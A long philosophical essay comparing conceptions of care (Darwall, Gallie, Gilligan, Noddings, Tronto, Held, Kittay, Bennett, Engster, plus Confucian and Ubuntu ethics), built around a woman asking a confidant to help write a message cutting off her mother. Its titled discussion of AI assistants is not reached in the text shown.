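# What it means to care for another person: care ethics, Confucian, Ubuntu and liberal accounts, and the helpfulness of AI assistants

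## What any account of caring for someone must settle

To care for another person is, roughly, to be concerned for their own sake with how their life goes, and to act on that concern. Almost everyone thinks this is good, but philosophers have long disagreed about what it requires. The disagreement shows in the case of an adult woman who has quarrelled with her mother, tells a confidant that she has decided to end contact, and asks for help writing the message.

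Suppose the confidant cares about her. The confidant might ask whether she is deciding because of the quarrel and will regret it in a year, and might stall or refuse to write if the break seems a serious mistake. This is intervening care, which means acting for someone's good on the carer's own judgement, against their wishes if need be. A different confidant would treat the decision as hers, ask what she wants to say and help her say it well. This is deferential care, which means helping a person pursue the ends she has chosen and leaving the choice to her. A third would help with the message but look for wording that lets the mother write back some day. This is relationship-preserving care, which means protecting or repairing the relationships in which the person lives.

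Most confidants would do a little of each. But once the woman (the "cared-for", the usual term for the person who receives care) has listened to the doubts and still wants the message to be sent and to be final, no confidant can provide all three kinds of care.

Some philosophers would not call deference care. In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Stephen Darwall (2002) distinguishes caring for someone, which is wanting what is good for her for her own sake, from respecting her, which is letting her dignity as a free agent govern how one treats her. He gives the example of a toddler who will not eat broccoli. The refusal may matter to the parent only as a sign that eating it would be frustrating or unpleasant for the child. Once the child has become a competent agent, her will carries independent weight, and a parent who still considers only her good is objectionably paternalistic. By this distinction,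 a confidant who writes the message simply because the choice is the woman's shows her respect but perhaps not care.

Darwall's distinction is a good one, but accounts of care can still disagree about deference. Darwall grants that helping someone realise her values is almost always a significant part of advancing her welfare, so a confidant can defer out of care as well as out of respect. The disagreement is also more than verbal, because it involves whether a person can care well for an adult without respecting her. Anyone who thinks this is impossible will see deference as part of caring. The phrase "deferential care" slightly favours that view.

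### One concept, rival conceptions

These confidants may disagree about the same thing, or they may be using one word for several. Political philosophers faced the same question about justice. In *Justice as Fairness*, the opening chapter of *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls followed the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating the concept of justice from conceptions of it. People with opposed principles can share the concept, agreeing that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims. They hold different conceptions when they disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper.

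The same distinction between concept and conception applies to care. The shared concept is being concerned for a particular person for that person's own sake, and acting on that concern. A conception of care is a worked-out answer to what such concern requires. Rawls remarked that the distinction "settles no important questions", and this is true of care too. The distinction shows that the confidants have a common subject, but not which of them is right.

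Legal Theory Lexicon's *Concepts and Conceptions* (2004), a primer for law students, traces the distinction to *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), in which the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that the proper use of some concepts "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". Gallie's examples included art, democracy and social justice. To show how such a dispute could be rational, Gallie imagined a championship with no points and no umpires. Each team bowls in its own style, one for speed and another for direction, and its supporters call it the true champions because they believe it plays the game best. An essentially contested concept works like the title of champion. People use it to praise an achievement with several parts, which they can rank in different orders. Nobody can predict what will deserve the praise when circumstances change, and each party knows that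 others dispute its own use of the concept and has some grasp of their reasons.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* applies Gallie's label, "essentially contested concept", to care. Care meets most of his conditions, but one is doubtful. Gallie saw that people who seem to dispute one concept might be using the same word for two different ideas, so he required that the rivals all trace their use to an exemplar whose authority they accept. Care has no founding team or text. Its most likely exemplar is an adult looking after a small child, and if that is right, it helps explain why the dispute lasts. Nobody expects a toddler to direct its own life, and protecting the toddler usually also involves protecting its tie to its family. A grown daughter has her own judgement, and her good may conflict with the family's peace. This explanation is a conjecture, and traditions with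 separate histories may have started from different exemplars, as Gallie conceded in the case of art.

Legal Theory Lexicon points out that people can contest a concept for centuries and still eventually agree, and Rawls's way of drawing the distinction allows for that. Even if care turns out to be contested only in this weaker sense, Gallie's advice about opponents still applies. He thought that someone who recognises a concept as essentially contested will treat the uses she rejects as having "permanent potential critical value" for her own.

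### Four questions

A conception of care that can guide the confidant has to answer at least these:

1. Whose judgement fixes what is good for the person?
2. What may the carer do against the person's wishes?
3. Does the claim to care come from need, from choice, from a role or from a shared life?
4. What counts as having succeeded?

A person's welfare, or well-being, is how well her life goes for her, as distinct from how admirable it is or how useful to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists say that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists say that it is getting what one wants, often with the proviso that one is well informed. Objective-list theorists say that certain things, such as friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Each theory makes some people more credible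 judges of a person's welfare than others, though none specifies who should judge. If welfare is getting what one wants, the woman is probably the best authority on hers, though she may misjudge what she will want next year. If family ties are on the objective list, the confidant could in principle see what she is about to lose more clearly than she does.

Darwall gives a reason to doubt that the woman's own verdict is always final. A depressed man may agree that an evening with friends would be better for him than staying in bed, and then ask why that should matter, since he does not think himself worth caring for. He knows that what he prefers is not what would benefit him. But such cases do not give carers special insight into what is good for someone. Darwall also imagines a novelist who happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two friends who care about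 the novelist could agree on every other fact and still disagree about whether the illusion is good for him. The woman and her confidant may disagree about her mother in the same way. More information might not resolve their disagreement, so an account of care must settle whose view should prevail when it doesn't.

A confidant who sees the woman's good more clearly than she does may still have no right to impose it. The usual reason is her autonomy, meaning her standing and ability to direct her own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes two families of conditions for autonomy, competence and authenticity. Competence includes capacities such as rational thought and self-control. Authenticity requires that a person's motives be in some sense her own and not the product of manipulation. The entry also separates basic autonomy,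 which most adults have, from an ideal that few or no people attain. A woman who is angry after a quarrel may therefore fall well short of the ideal without losing her standing to decide.

Paternalism means overriding or bypassing someone's choice for their own good. A confidant who secretly softens the message and lets her think it says what she asked for is plainly being paternalistic, while one who only asks "are you sure?" is not. Refusing to write the message is harder to classify, since she can still write it herself. The stakes also seem to matter. Many people who would let her decide about the message would hide the sleeping pills from a suicidal spouse, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* uses to test where the concept begins.

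An account of care must also settle why the confidant owes her anything. The obvious answer is that she needs help, and some care ethicists build need into the definition of care. Diemut Bubeck, whose work is discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on care ethics, restricts care to meeting needs that a person cannot meet herself, and classes other help as service. The woman can presumably write a message, so drafting it for her is a service by Bubeck's test, unless she needs company at a bad moment, which nobody can supply for herself. Another answer is that she chose to ask, and without her request the same help might have been meddling. If the claim comes from a role, the confidant's duties depend on who the confidant is. An aunt has duties that a colleague lacks, and if she is the mother's sister, she has some to the mother as well. If the claim comes from a shared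 life, the relationship itself is a reason to help, even if nobody chose it and no recognised role describes it.

These answers differ on whom care may leave out. Care based on need can extend to a stranger, while care based on role or shared life favours people who are already close. Role and shared life may also give the mother a claim on the confidant, even though she has asked for nothing. An account based only on the woman's request can leave the mother out.

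Care for the woman could succeed in several ways. Her life might go better, she might do what she decided to do and be able to stand by it, or her tie with her mother might survive. One of these can happen without the others: she could be reconciled with her mother but miserable, or free but lonely. The verdict may also change between the evening she sends the message and ten years later. On most views, good intentions are not enough. The political theorist Joan Tronto counts competence among the elements of care, so a well-meant but botched attempt falls short of it. Some care ethicists add that care is complete only when the person cared for receives it as care, which the carer cannot bring about alone.

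### Four traditions, each with its own quarrels

Care ethics took shape in the 1980s in the work of the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings. Its defenders start from the fact that people depend on others, and they consider the particular person and relationship before general rules.

Liberal respect for autonomy draws on Immanuel Kant and John Stuart Mill. Liberals hold that an adult is entitled to run her own life, so anyone who wants to help her should normally do so on her terms.

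Confucian ethics, which began in ancient China, centres on *ren*, translated as benevolence or humaneness. Confucians give family relationships priority and rely on *li*, the norms of ritual and proper conduct, to guide how people fulfil each role.

Ubuntu is a southern African ethic. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz explains in *The African Ethic of Ubuntu* (2019) that the word literally means "humanness". A person shows humanness by prizing communal relationships. The ethic's best-known saying is that a person is a person through other persons.

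No tradition has its own distinct kind of care with one answer to each question. Care ethicists disagree about what care is. Michael Slote equates it with an attitude of empathy, while Virginia Held says that it characterises a relation between people more than anyone's disposition. Bubeck denies that people can care for themselves, but Daniel Engster's definition allows it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism, Kantian liberals often reject paternalism towards competent adults outright, whereas consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can accept it when it does more good than harm. Confucius's successors Mencius and Xunzi disagreed about whether human nature inclines towards goodness, which affects how much of *ren* a person has to learn.

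Ubuntu thinkers disagree on a central question, whether the community's interests come before the individual's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hunhu/Ubuntu in the Traditional Thought of Southern Africa* ranks the community's interests higher and describes the individual as "submerged within the community". The same entry reports Michael Onyebuchi Eze's opposing view that neither has priority, because individual and community form each other at the same time. A confidant who followed Eze could not tell the woman that her family's wishes outrank hers merely because the family is the larger unit.

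None of these traditions is the outlook of a whole people. Gilligan identified a "different voice" in moral reasoning partly through studies of girls, but she defined it by theme, not gender. Liberal autonomy is a modern idea, and feminist philosophers in the West have been among its sharpest critics. In *Care Ethics*, the philosopher Jonathan Kwan finds common ground among African, Confucian and care-ethical writing but insists that there is no single African moral theory.

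Ubuntu gives a further reason for caution. *Ubuntu and the globalisation of Southern African thought and society* (2001) describes how academic philosophers made the word a key concept for evoking African social life before the European conquest, and Eze suspects that much of this writing romanticises the past as a time when everyone agreed. The ideas philosophers have drawn from proverbs are evidence about a moral tradition, but weak evidence about what any given Zulu or Shona speaker believes. A woman who has quarrelled with her mother may want the kind of confidant Mill would have recommended, or one who will try to change her mind, whether she lives in Harare or London.

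## Care ethics: attending and responding to a particular person

Care ethics began as a criticism of how psychologists measured moral maturity. Lawrence Kohlberg, a Harvard psychologist and Gilligan's mentor, had described six stages of moral development. In the two lowest, people judge fairness by their own needs; in the next two, by what their society agrees on; and in the two highest, by principles of equality and reciprocity that they would uphold even against their society. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kohlberg found that girls, whom he included in his studies only later, scored significantly lower than boys. Gilligan suspected that a flaw in the scale caused the difference.

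She recalls in NYU Skirball's *Disrupting the Story* (2026) that she wrote her original paper for herself, convinced that nobody was interested. Her students then passed mimeographed copies to friends, who passed them on.

### Jake and Amy

In one of Kohlberg's test stories, a man named Heinz cannot afford a drug that could save his dying wife, and the druggist refuses to lower the price. The question is whether Heinz should steal the drug. *Images of Relationship* (2005), a chapter reprinted from Gilligan's 1982 book *In a Different Voice*, compares the answers of two bright eleven-year-olds in the same class, Jake and Amy.

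Jake thinks the dilemma is "sort of like a math problem with humans", and he is sure that Heinz should steal the drug. He says the druggist can get his thousand dollars later from rich people with cancer, but Heinz can't get his wife back. He thinks Heinz should steal the drug even if Heinz doesn't love her, and that a judge would probably agree.

Amy doesn't think Heinz should steal the drug, "but his wife shouldn't die either". She suggests he might borrow the money. If he stole the drug, she says, he might go to jail, and if his wife then got sicker he couldn't get her more of it. She thinks Heinz and the druggist should talk until they find another way. The interviewer keeps repeating the question, as if Amy had not answered it, and she grows less and less sure of herself. On Kohlberg's scale, Jake's answers fall between stages three and four, and Amy's fall between two and three, a full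 stage lower.

Gilligan argues that Amy was answering a different question from the one the interviewer had in mind. The interviewer wanted to know whether Heinz should act, but Amy assumed that he should and was considering whether stealing was the way to do it. Jake saw a conflict between life and property that logic could resolve, while Amy saw a druggist failing to respond to a dying woman, and a group of people who would still need one another afterwards. Gilligan finds the logic of justice in Jake's answer and the beginnings of an ethic of care in Amy's, and she declines to rank them.

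One can fairly criticize Amy for changing the story. The druggist has already refused, and though she would appeal to other people who could help, she never explains what Heinz should do if they all refuse too. Jake considers what sentence Heinz should get, but he overlooks who would look after the wife while Heinz served it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a suggestion by Vanessa Siddle Walker and John Snarey that people might resolve the dilemma differently if Heinz were Black, since Black men in the United States are disproportionately likely to be arrested. If so, Amy's worry about jail seems more realistic than timid.

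Gilligan wrote that she chose Amy to expose a problem of interpretation, not to illustrate sex differences as such. Many readers still took her to be claiming that women reason about care and men about justice, and critics objected that she had drawn on narrow groups, such as students at elite colleges. Jaffee and Hyde, in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation*, pooled later research and found that women used care reasoning slightly more than men, by 0.28 of a standard deviation, while men used justice reasoning slightly more than women, by 0.19. If scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen woman would outscore a randomly chosen man on care about 58 times in 100. *Gender Differences in Moral Sensitivity* (2011), which combined 19 studies of a related ability, found a gap of 0.25 in women's favour. These differences are far too small to support talk of a women's morality and a men's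 morality. Care ethics does not need that division, because whether Amy noticed something that Kohlberg missed does not depend on how many girls would have noticed it.

### Caring from the inside

Gilligan had described a way of reasoning, while Noddings (1984), in *Caring*, tried to describe what goes on in a person who cares, beginning with attention. She calls this attention engrossment, which means taking in what another person is going through without first judging it or planning what to do. She distinguishes it from putting oneself in someone's shoes, since a person who asks "how would I feel?" is still thinking about herself. Her example, which Aiken reprints in *Feminist Ethics*, is a lunch with colleagues, one of whom she has never much respected. He begins to talk, without his usual defences, about his time in the wartime navy and how it led him to teach. She would have acted differently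 in his place, but that no longer matters to her. She feels what he says he felt, and although her professional opinion of him stays the same, she is now ready to care for him.

Engrossment leads to what Noddings calls motivational displacement, in which the carer's energy goes into the other person's needs and projects almost as if they were her own. A teacher who loves mathematics might decide that a pupil who hates it will do well once he learns to love it, and try to change his attitude. Noddings thinks this teacher has projected her own world onto the boy and turned him into an object of study. A caring teacher would start from his view of mathematics as bleak and boring, and ask why anyone who saw it that way would learn it. He might find a reason of his own, or he might honestly reject the subject.

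Noddings stops short of deferential care, although her account may sound like it. The carer's energy flows towards the other person and "perhaps, although not necessarily, toward his ends". In a later essay, *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring*, Noddings adds that a carer may disapprove of what someone wants to do, or lack the means to help. She should then look for a response that keeps their relation intact. Schools, for example, rightly assume that children need to learn to read, whether or not the children ask to. But Noddings objects to the conscientious teacher who has decided what all her pupils need before she meets them.

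Caring does not always require visible action. Noddings imagines a mother whose grown son leaves home in anger. The mother may not try to reconcile with him because she believes he has to work things out alone. If the silence lasts two years, it would be odd to say that she did not care about him during that time.

Noddings admits that her whole project depends on how a carer knows that she has taken in the other person and not her own idea of him. She compares engrossment to a pain in the mouth. The sufferer may be wrong that it is a toothache but can't be wrong that it hurts, and in the same way the carer's feeling makes no claim to knowledge that could turn out false. The comparison is unconvincing because the pain belongs to the person who feels it, whereas the carer's feeling is supposed to be partly someone else's. A confidant who feels regret while listening to the woman who is breaking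 with her mother has certainly felt something, but the woman may not regret anything. The safest check is to ask her and, at least some of the time, to believe her answer.

Noddings also has to explain why anyone should care when they don't feel like it. In natural caring, the carer wants to help. A mother who gets up for her crying baby usually wants to get up, and Noddings compares her feeling that she must do something to the "must" of someone tied to a chair who wants to get free. Ethical caring takes over when the impulse is weak or meets resistance, for instance because the carer dislikes the person in need. The carer then draws on memories of caring and being cared for, which have given her a picture of herself at her best, and asks what kind of person she would be if she refused. Noddings answers the charge of vanity by arguing that nobody could form such a picture without first having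 cared about others, so self-regard can't be its source. She accepts Kant's distinction between acting from duty and acting from love, but she does not rank duty higher, and she holds that ethical caring aims to restore natural caring.

Noddings gives principles a small role. People who share a principle can come to despise those who don't, and she thinks much of the world's violence is done in the name of principle. She also rejects universalizability, the requirement that if one person ought to do something in certain conditions, anyone in sufficiently similar conditions ought to do it too. She argues that conditions are rarely similar enough, and that making two cases look alike means leaving out details, often the ones that made the case hard. She keeps ordinary rules of conduct, such as politeness to colleagues, because they save effort, but thinks a carer must know when to drop them.

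Noddings's argument is stronger against simple rules than against universalizability. Someone can agree that every detail matters and still think that anyone who faced exactly those details ought to do the same. Noddings would probably answer that the details include who the carer is and what she has lived through, so no two people ever face the same ones. That may be true, but it makes it hard for one carer to learn from another's mistakes.

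### Tronto's phases, and a fridge with nothing in it

Noddings focuses on what happens between two people. Tronto, a political theorist, is more interested in care as work that many people can share, shirk or push onto someone else. She divides care into phases and pairs each with a moral quality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the original four phases, and Tronto later added a fifth. To illustrate, suppose a widower of eighty, home after a hip operation, has stopped eating properly.

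*Caring about* means noticing a need, which takes attentiveness. The man's elder son telephones every Sunday, hears that all is well and believes it. His daughter notices the need when she visits and finds only a jar of mustard and some old milk in the fridge.

*Taking care of* means accepting that one has to see to the need, and the quality it requires is responsibility. Care can fail here even when everybody knows about the problem. For example, the daughter tells her two brothers, and for two weeks each of the three assumes one of the others has arranged something.

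*Care-giving* is the hands-on work, which takes competence. The daughter finally cooks her father a week of dinners, salting them as usual even though he has a weak heart and his doctor has told him to avoid salt. She loves him, has noticed his need and has accepted responsibility for it, but she has still cared for him badly.

*Care-receiving* is the father's response to the dinners, which he scrapes into the bin. The matching quality is responsiveness, which involves considering his position as he sees it and remembering how easily people can mistreat someone who depends on them. He can still cook, but he can't get to the shop, and he hates eating alone. Some care ethicists would say that his daughter had not yet cared for him, since he never took the dinners as care. Either way, she has learnt that she misread the need and has to start again with noticing.

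*Caring with*, the later addition, concerns whether people share the work of care on terms they can all trust. Its qualities include communication, respect and solidarity. The daughter now drives her father to the shop every Saturday and stays for lunch, and he eats well. Her brothers send money, and the three have never discussed why the driving fell to her. The care has succeeded between father and daughter, but Tronto would still find fault with it. Her phrase "privileged irresponsibility" describes people who can pay for care, hand the work to someone else and never have to answer for how well it goes.

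In Utne Reader's *The Deeply Political Act of Caring*, Tronto argues that each kind of work develops the quality it requires. People who work in women's shelters, for example, are more likely to spot victims of abuse elsewhere, because they have learnt what to look for. If she is right, the son who heard nothing wrong on Sundays may have missed the problem because he has never had to look in anyone's fridge, not because he is a colder person than his sister. That would also make an unequal division of care hard to undo, because the people who escape the work never learn to see it.

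Tronto and Berenice Fisher defined care as everything people do to maintain and repair their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. Critics say this definition is so broad that almost any human activity counts as care. Tronto's phases are still useful because someone who wants to know why care went wrong can go through them in order, which Noddings's account of engrossment doesn't allow.

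### Relations and dependency

Held focuses on the relation rather than the carer. Her model is the relation between what she calls mothering persons and children, who do not meet as strangers and bargain over terms. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that theories of rights presuppose people who are already connected to one another, and that care is therefore the more basic value.

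Many close relations are bad, though, so Held needs a way to tell the good from the bad. *Values in Good Caring Relations* (Randall, 2018) draws seven values from her work: attentiveness, empathy, mutual concern, sensitivity, responsiveness, taking responsibility and trustworthiness. No carer can supply mutual concern alone, which shows why Held speaks of relations. Randall objects that Held does not sufficiently justify the list and omits competence and respect. Omitting respect is serious, because a confidant could be attentive, empathetic and trustworthy towards the woman who is breaking with her mother and still treat her decision as a symptom of distress, much as Darwall's parent treats a toddler's refusal of broccoli.

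The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay starts from people who cannot look after themselves. *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability* (Kittay, 2011) describes her daughter Sesha, then aged 40, who has a severe intellectual disability, mild cerebral palsy and seizures. Sesha cannot speak, read or walk unaided. She loves music, bathing, good food and company. Many disability campaigners have fought for independence, which Judy Heumann, a founder of the Independent Living Movement, took to mean making one's own decisions, whoever does the physical work. Kittay values what they achieved, but she thinks this ideal leaves out people like Sesha, who find making choices difficult. She also thinks it can reduce the person who washes and dresses someone to an instrument of that person's independence. She prefers to treat dependence as ordinary, since everyone has been an infant and anyone can fall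 ill.

Kittay also argues that if autonomy is the norm for all dealings between people, the only option for someone who lacks it is paternalism. She thinks there is a better one, and in an interview with Potma (2016), *The completion of care as taking up of another's actions as care*, she illustrates it with an episode from Sesha's life. Peggy, Sesha's carer, was trying to get her to do exercises that a therapist had said she needed, but Sesha took no notice. Peggy looked at her closely, followed her eyes and realised she was watching a leaf fall. Kittay used "Not my way, your way Sesha" as a heading in her book *Love's Labor*, and says the thought has guided her ever since.

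Sesha could not have told Peggy what she was doing, but another person could find out by looking. This strongly supports Noddings's claim that care begins with attention, but it is weaker support for letting the cared-for person lead. Peggy could presumably wait for the leaf to land and try the exercises again. But if Sesha never took any interest in them, someone would still have to decide how much they mattered to her health and how hard to press her, and watching her eyes would not be enough to settle that.

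### Strangers, exploited carers and conflicting needs

In *Caring*, Noddings wrote that she had no obligation to care for starving children in Africa. She pictures each person at the centre of widening circles, with family and friends nearest and colleagues farther out, and she thinks, as Confucians do, that care should vary with closeness. Chains of connection reach beyond the circles to people such as a daughter's future husband or next year's pupils. A stranger who turns up at the door also has a claim, and Noddings admits that a caring person dreads him because she can't easily refuse. But she sees no obligation where no response is possible, and distant children could not respond to her care unless she abandoned the people she was already obliged to care for. Critics, including Tronto and the political theorist Fiona Robinson, objected that this excuses the well-off from thinking about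 world poverty and its causes.

Noddings later gave distant people a larger place in her account. She distinguished caring-for, which happens face to face, from caring-about, which is concern for people one will never meet. (Tronto uses "caring about" to mean noticing a need.) Noddings still rejected the philosopher Peter Singer's claim that anyone in an affluent society who gives less than one per cent of their income to relieve extreme poverty is doing something seriously wrong. A family may need the money for a sick child or an ageing parent. Even an expensive operation on the family dog may be defensible, she thinks, because the owner took on responsibility for it. She would prefer a one per cent tax, since governments do not face sudden emergencies as families do.

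That is a reasonable answer for the family with the sick child. It is a weaker answer for a household that has no emergency and spends the money on a better car, and Noddings does not explain what such a household owes while no such tax exists. Robinson's reply is more promising because she studies relations of dependency and vulnerability that already cross borders. Other care ethicists have pointed to the migrant women who do much of the care work in richer countries. A family that employs one of these women is arguably connected to the children she left at home, even if it has never asked about them.

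The worry about exploitation came mainly from other feminists. Women have done most of the world's caring, often unpaid, and some critics suspected that Gilligan and Noddings had mistaken a habit of subordination for a moral insight. They called care ethics a "slave morality", after Nietzsche's idea that oppressed people come to see their subservience as a virtue. Wilson (1988), in *Is a "Feminine" Ethic Enough?*, argued that a caring attitude is important but will not lead to a moral society if people practise it within a patriarchal one.

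Noddings replies that nobody is permanently the carer. In mature relationships people change places, and even an infant contributes by smiling and wriggling. But these responses don't make the division of work fair, since a wife whose husband thanks her warmly every evening may still be doing all the work. Kittay has a better answer. She points out that people in subordinate positions may have learnt something true from their work, and that those who escape it can easily end up sharing their former masters' contempt for it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also wants society to fund support for everyone who cares for a dependent person, much as a doula looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. This meets the objection, but it relies on a principle of justice that Kittay adds to Rawls's and that doesn't follow from engrossment or motivational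 displacement.

The last objection is that care ethics offers no guidance when needs conflict. Noddings considers a Ms. Brown, whose child falls ill after she has promised to go to the symphony with her husband. The child is feverish, though not in clear danger, and keeps asking Ms. Brown whether she must go. Rules such as "put your child first" are useless to her, Noddings says, because sometimes the husband should come first. Ms. Brown should think the matter through, then set her reasoning aside and look again at her child and husband. Perhaps she sees that the child is still anxious and her husband is annoyed but not hurt, so she stays home. Her decision can be right even if the child is sound asleep half an hour later, because what matters is whether she responded honestly to the needs she perceived.

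The philosopher James Rachels, among others, finds this too vague to guide anyone. The complaint is a little unfair, because Ms. Brown learns things by looking that she could not have learned from any rule. But once she has looked, she decides on the principle that distress counts for more than annoyance, even if she never puts it into words. Held and others accept that care ethics has room for some principles, and several care ethicists would give priority to whoever is most vulnerable.

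Such a principle would settle Ms. Brown's evening. It helps less with the message to the estranged mother, where both women may be badly hurt and it is unclear which is more vulnerable. Looking again also works less well there, because the confidant can watch the daughter's face as she talks but knows the mother only from the daughter's account of the quarrel.

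## Must the person cared for accept it as care?

The widower threw away his daughter's dinners, which were bad for him because she had salted them. Suppose instead that she had cooked exactly what he needed, and he threw it away because he hated accepting help. Many people would say that she cared for him well and he was being stubborn. Kittay would say that she had not yet cared for him, and Noddings would say that the two were not, at that moment, in a caring relation.

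Requiring acceptance gives the person cared for a kind of veto. This is attractive because people have done a lot of harm in the name of care, often to people who objected at the time. It is also odd, because whether one person has cared can then depend on another person's pride or confusion.

### Noddings's two conditions

Noddings states her view almost as a definition, which Bennett (2023), in *Degrees of Care*, quotes and then criticises. Two people, W and X, are in a caring relation if and only if (i) W cares for X and (ii) X recognises that W cares for X. If C(W, X) means that W cares for X, and R(X, p) means that X recognises that p, then:

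Caring relation (W, X) ⇔ C(W, X) ∧ R(X, C(W, X))

In words, W must have the attitude that Noddings describes, with its engrossment and motivational displacement, and X must notice that she has it.

Noddings thinks the person cared for can respond without saying thank you. Open acknowledgement counts, but so does fresh energy for a project the carer has encouraged, or just a "general glow of well-being". She thinks the response matters partly because carers who never get one wear themselves out, as happens to parents whose infants cannot respond in the normal way and teachers whose pupils never react. The response also shows the carer whether her efforts are working.

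These are good reasons to want a response, but they don't show that caring requires one. Noddings doesn't quite claim that it does. Her first condition for a caring relation is that W cares for X, so W can care while X notices nothing, though the relation is then missing. She adds that W may have done nothing wrong, since X may be paranoid, and that in such a case caring "has been only partly actualized". The silent mother she writes about, whose angry son may not know that she still cares, could fit this description.

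### Kittay's completion of care

Kittay makes the stronger claim that our actions are "not yet care" until the other person takes them up as care. She calls this the completion of care, and told Potma that she prefers "taking up" to "receiving" because receiving sounds passive. In his review of her 2019 book, Ethics of Care's *Learning from my daughter*, Robert Wilson also stresses that uptake gives the cared-for an active part in a relationship that can look one-sided. Kittay insisted on completion again in a podcast interview, Careful Thinking's *Disability, dependency, and care*.

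Her argument relies on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between task verbs and achievement verbs. Task verbs such as "hunt" and "treat" describe what someone is trying to do, while achievement verbs such as "find" and "cure" imply that they succeeded. A man can hunt for his keys without finding them, and a doctor can treat a patient without curing him. Kittay thinks that "care", in its full moral sense, is an achievement verb. She imagines someone who means to water a plant but picks up a glass of vinegar by mistake and kills it. Kittay thinks most of us would agree that good intentions did not make this care. When a carer fails only because the other person doesn't take up what she did, Kittay allows us to praise the carer for altruism or even heroism, but not as a carer.

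Completion is supposed to separate care from paternalism, which Kittay calls maternalism. A maternalistic carer thinks she already knows what is good for the other person, whereas a carer who needs his endorsement has to find out what he wants and needs as he sees it. She need not do whatever he asks, since Kittay says that a carer must refuse to take part in anything she knows to be immoral. But if good care requires endorsement, a benefit forced on an unwilling person who never comes to endorse it cannot be good care.

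Carers often can't get the endorsement in time. Parents in particular have to act before they know what their child will think, and tell themselves, "they will thank me later". Kittay accepts that this is a risk, and says that if the thanks never come, "maybe what you did wasn't care".

The word "later" weakens the protection considerably. A son who moves his mother into a nursing home against her wishes can feel sure that she will thank him later, as paternalists typically do. If she never does, he learns only after selling her house that he wasn't caring for her. Meanwhile, the definition does little to restrain him, because he can give up the word "care" and still think he did the right thing. Kittay hopes to encourage the habit of asking what his mother would endorse and looking hard for the answer, and that habit might restrain him.

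### Vague signs and degrees of care

Bennett opposes what he calls the recognition claim, that A has cared for B if and only if B recognises A's actions as caring. He denies that Tronto holds it, although Kittay counts her as an ally. For care-receiving, Tronto asks whether the carer has met the need, how well, and whether new needs have appeared. When the recipient can't answer, someone else who knows the situation may be able to. She even includes plants and environments among the things that respond to care. Her ideal is a process in which all the phases fit together, and she expects people to reach it rarely. By her account, the daughter who cooked the right dinners fell short of the ideal but still cared for her father.

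Bennett also complains that Noddings accepts so many signs of recognition that a carer can't tell what to look for. A pupil who becomes enthusiastic about chemistry may be responding to his teacher's care, or he may just like the subject. Noddings herself admits that someone who feels the absence of care may respond warmly anyway, out of what she calls "ethical heroism", so that the carer can't know she failed. Bennett is right that this makes recognition unsuitable as a strict condition, but it can still be useful evidence, as it was for the widower's daughter, who learnt more from the contents of the bin than she would have from a polite thank-you.

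Bennett's reply to the argument from achievement verbs is the most damaging. Doctors can cure a comatose patient of pneumonia without the patient finding out, so even a cure doesn't require recognition. The plant died because vinegar is bad for plants, and it would have done well on water without recognising anything. Both examples support the idea that care has to do some good, but not that the cared-for has to see it as care. Bennett adds that people differ from plants in a way that weakens Kittay's case, since a person can gain something from a failed attempt by sensing the wish behind it, as Kittay acknowledges.

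Bennett prefers to speak of degrees, from care to good care to optimal care, which is the best anyone could do in the circumstances. He borrows an example from the philosopher Stephanie Collins, in which two people each find an injured dog and drive it to a vet. One dog recovers, but the other driver gets caught in traffic and arrives five minutes too late to save the dog. It would be strange to say that only the first driver cared. Bennett does not explain how to measure the degrees, and he doubts whether anyone should try.

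Kittay could answer that ordinary care comes in degrees, and that only the moral ideal, which she writes as CARE to distinguish it from everyday usage, needs the other person's acceptance to be complete. That would avoid the absurdity, but it would also make her disagreement with Bennett much smaller, because he could agree that the best care usually includes acceptance.

Other critics think Kittay asks too much of the person cared for. One of her essays has "a duty to receive care graciously" in its title, and such a duty could weigh heavily on someone who needs help getting out of bed every morning. Two reviewers of her 2019 book admired its personal manner but disliked its account of paid care. They took the book to require disabled people to include their carers as participants in all their dealings with others. Kittay responded with a letter, which Mintz and Wasserman (2020) answered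 in *Kevin Mintz and David Wasserman Reply*.

The demand comes from Kittay's worry that an ideal of independence can reduce an assistant to a tool. The worry is serious, but it doesn't justify the demand. A man who takes his assistant to a restaurant may want her to cut up his food and leave the conversation to him and his friend. He owes her courtesy, fair pay and probably some gratitude, but he can accept her help as care without inviting her into the conversation. Kittay could therefore concede this point to Mintz and Wasserman and still hold that care is complete only when the person cared for accepts it as care.

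### A standard that doesn't depend on thanks

Engster (2026), in *Does Care Need Completing?*, argues that completion does not reliably distinguish good care from bad or effectively protect people from paternalistic abuse, the two purposes Kittay gives it. Someone who depends on a carer may endorse poor treatment because she has never known better, or because she is afraid of losing what she has. On Engster's reading of Kittay, endorsement can also be implicit, which makes it easy to mistake silence for endorsement. *Ethics of assertive care in mental health* describes this risk in the case of a man called Albert, whose carers might one day arrange for strangers to clean his house and check his boiler. It warns that professionals may think people agree simply because they do not object.

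Engster prefers an objective standard, which he builds on Darwall's rational care theory of welfare. Darwall defines what is good for a friend as what it would be rational or justified to want for her sake, insofar as one cares for her. Most people would instead define care in terms of welfare, saying that to care for a friend is to want what is good for her. On Darwall's account, the friend's own view is evidence about her welfare, but it doesn't determine what is good for her.

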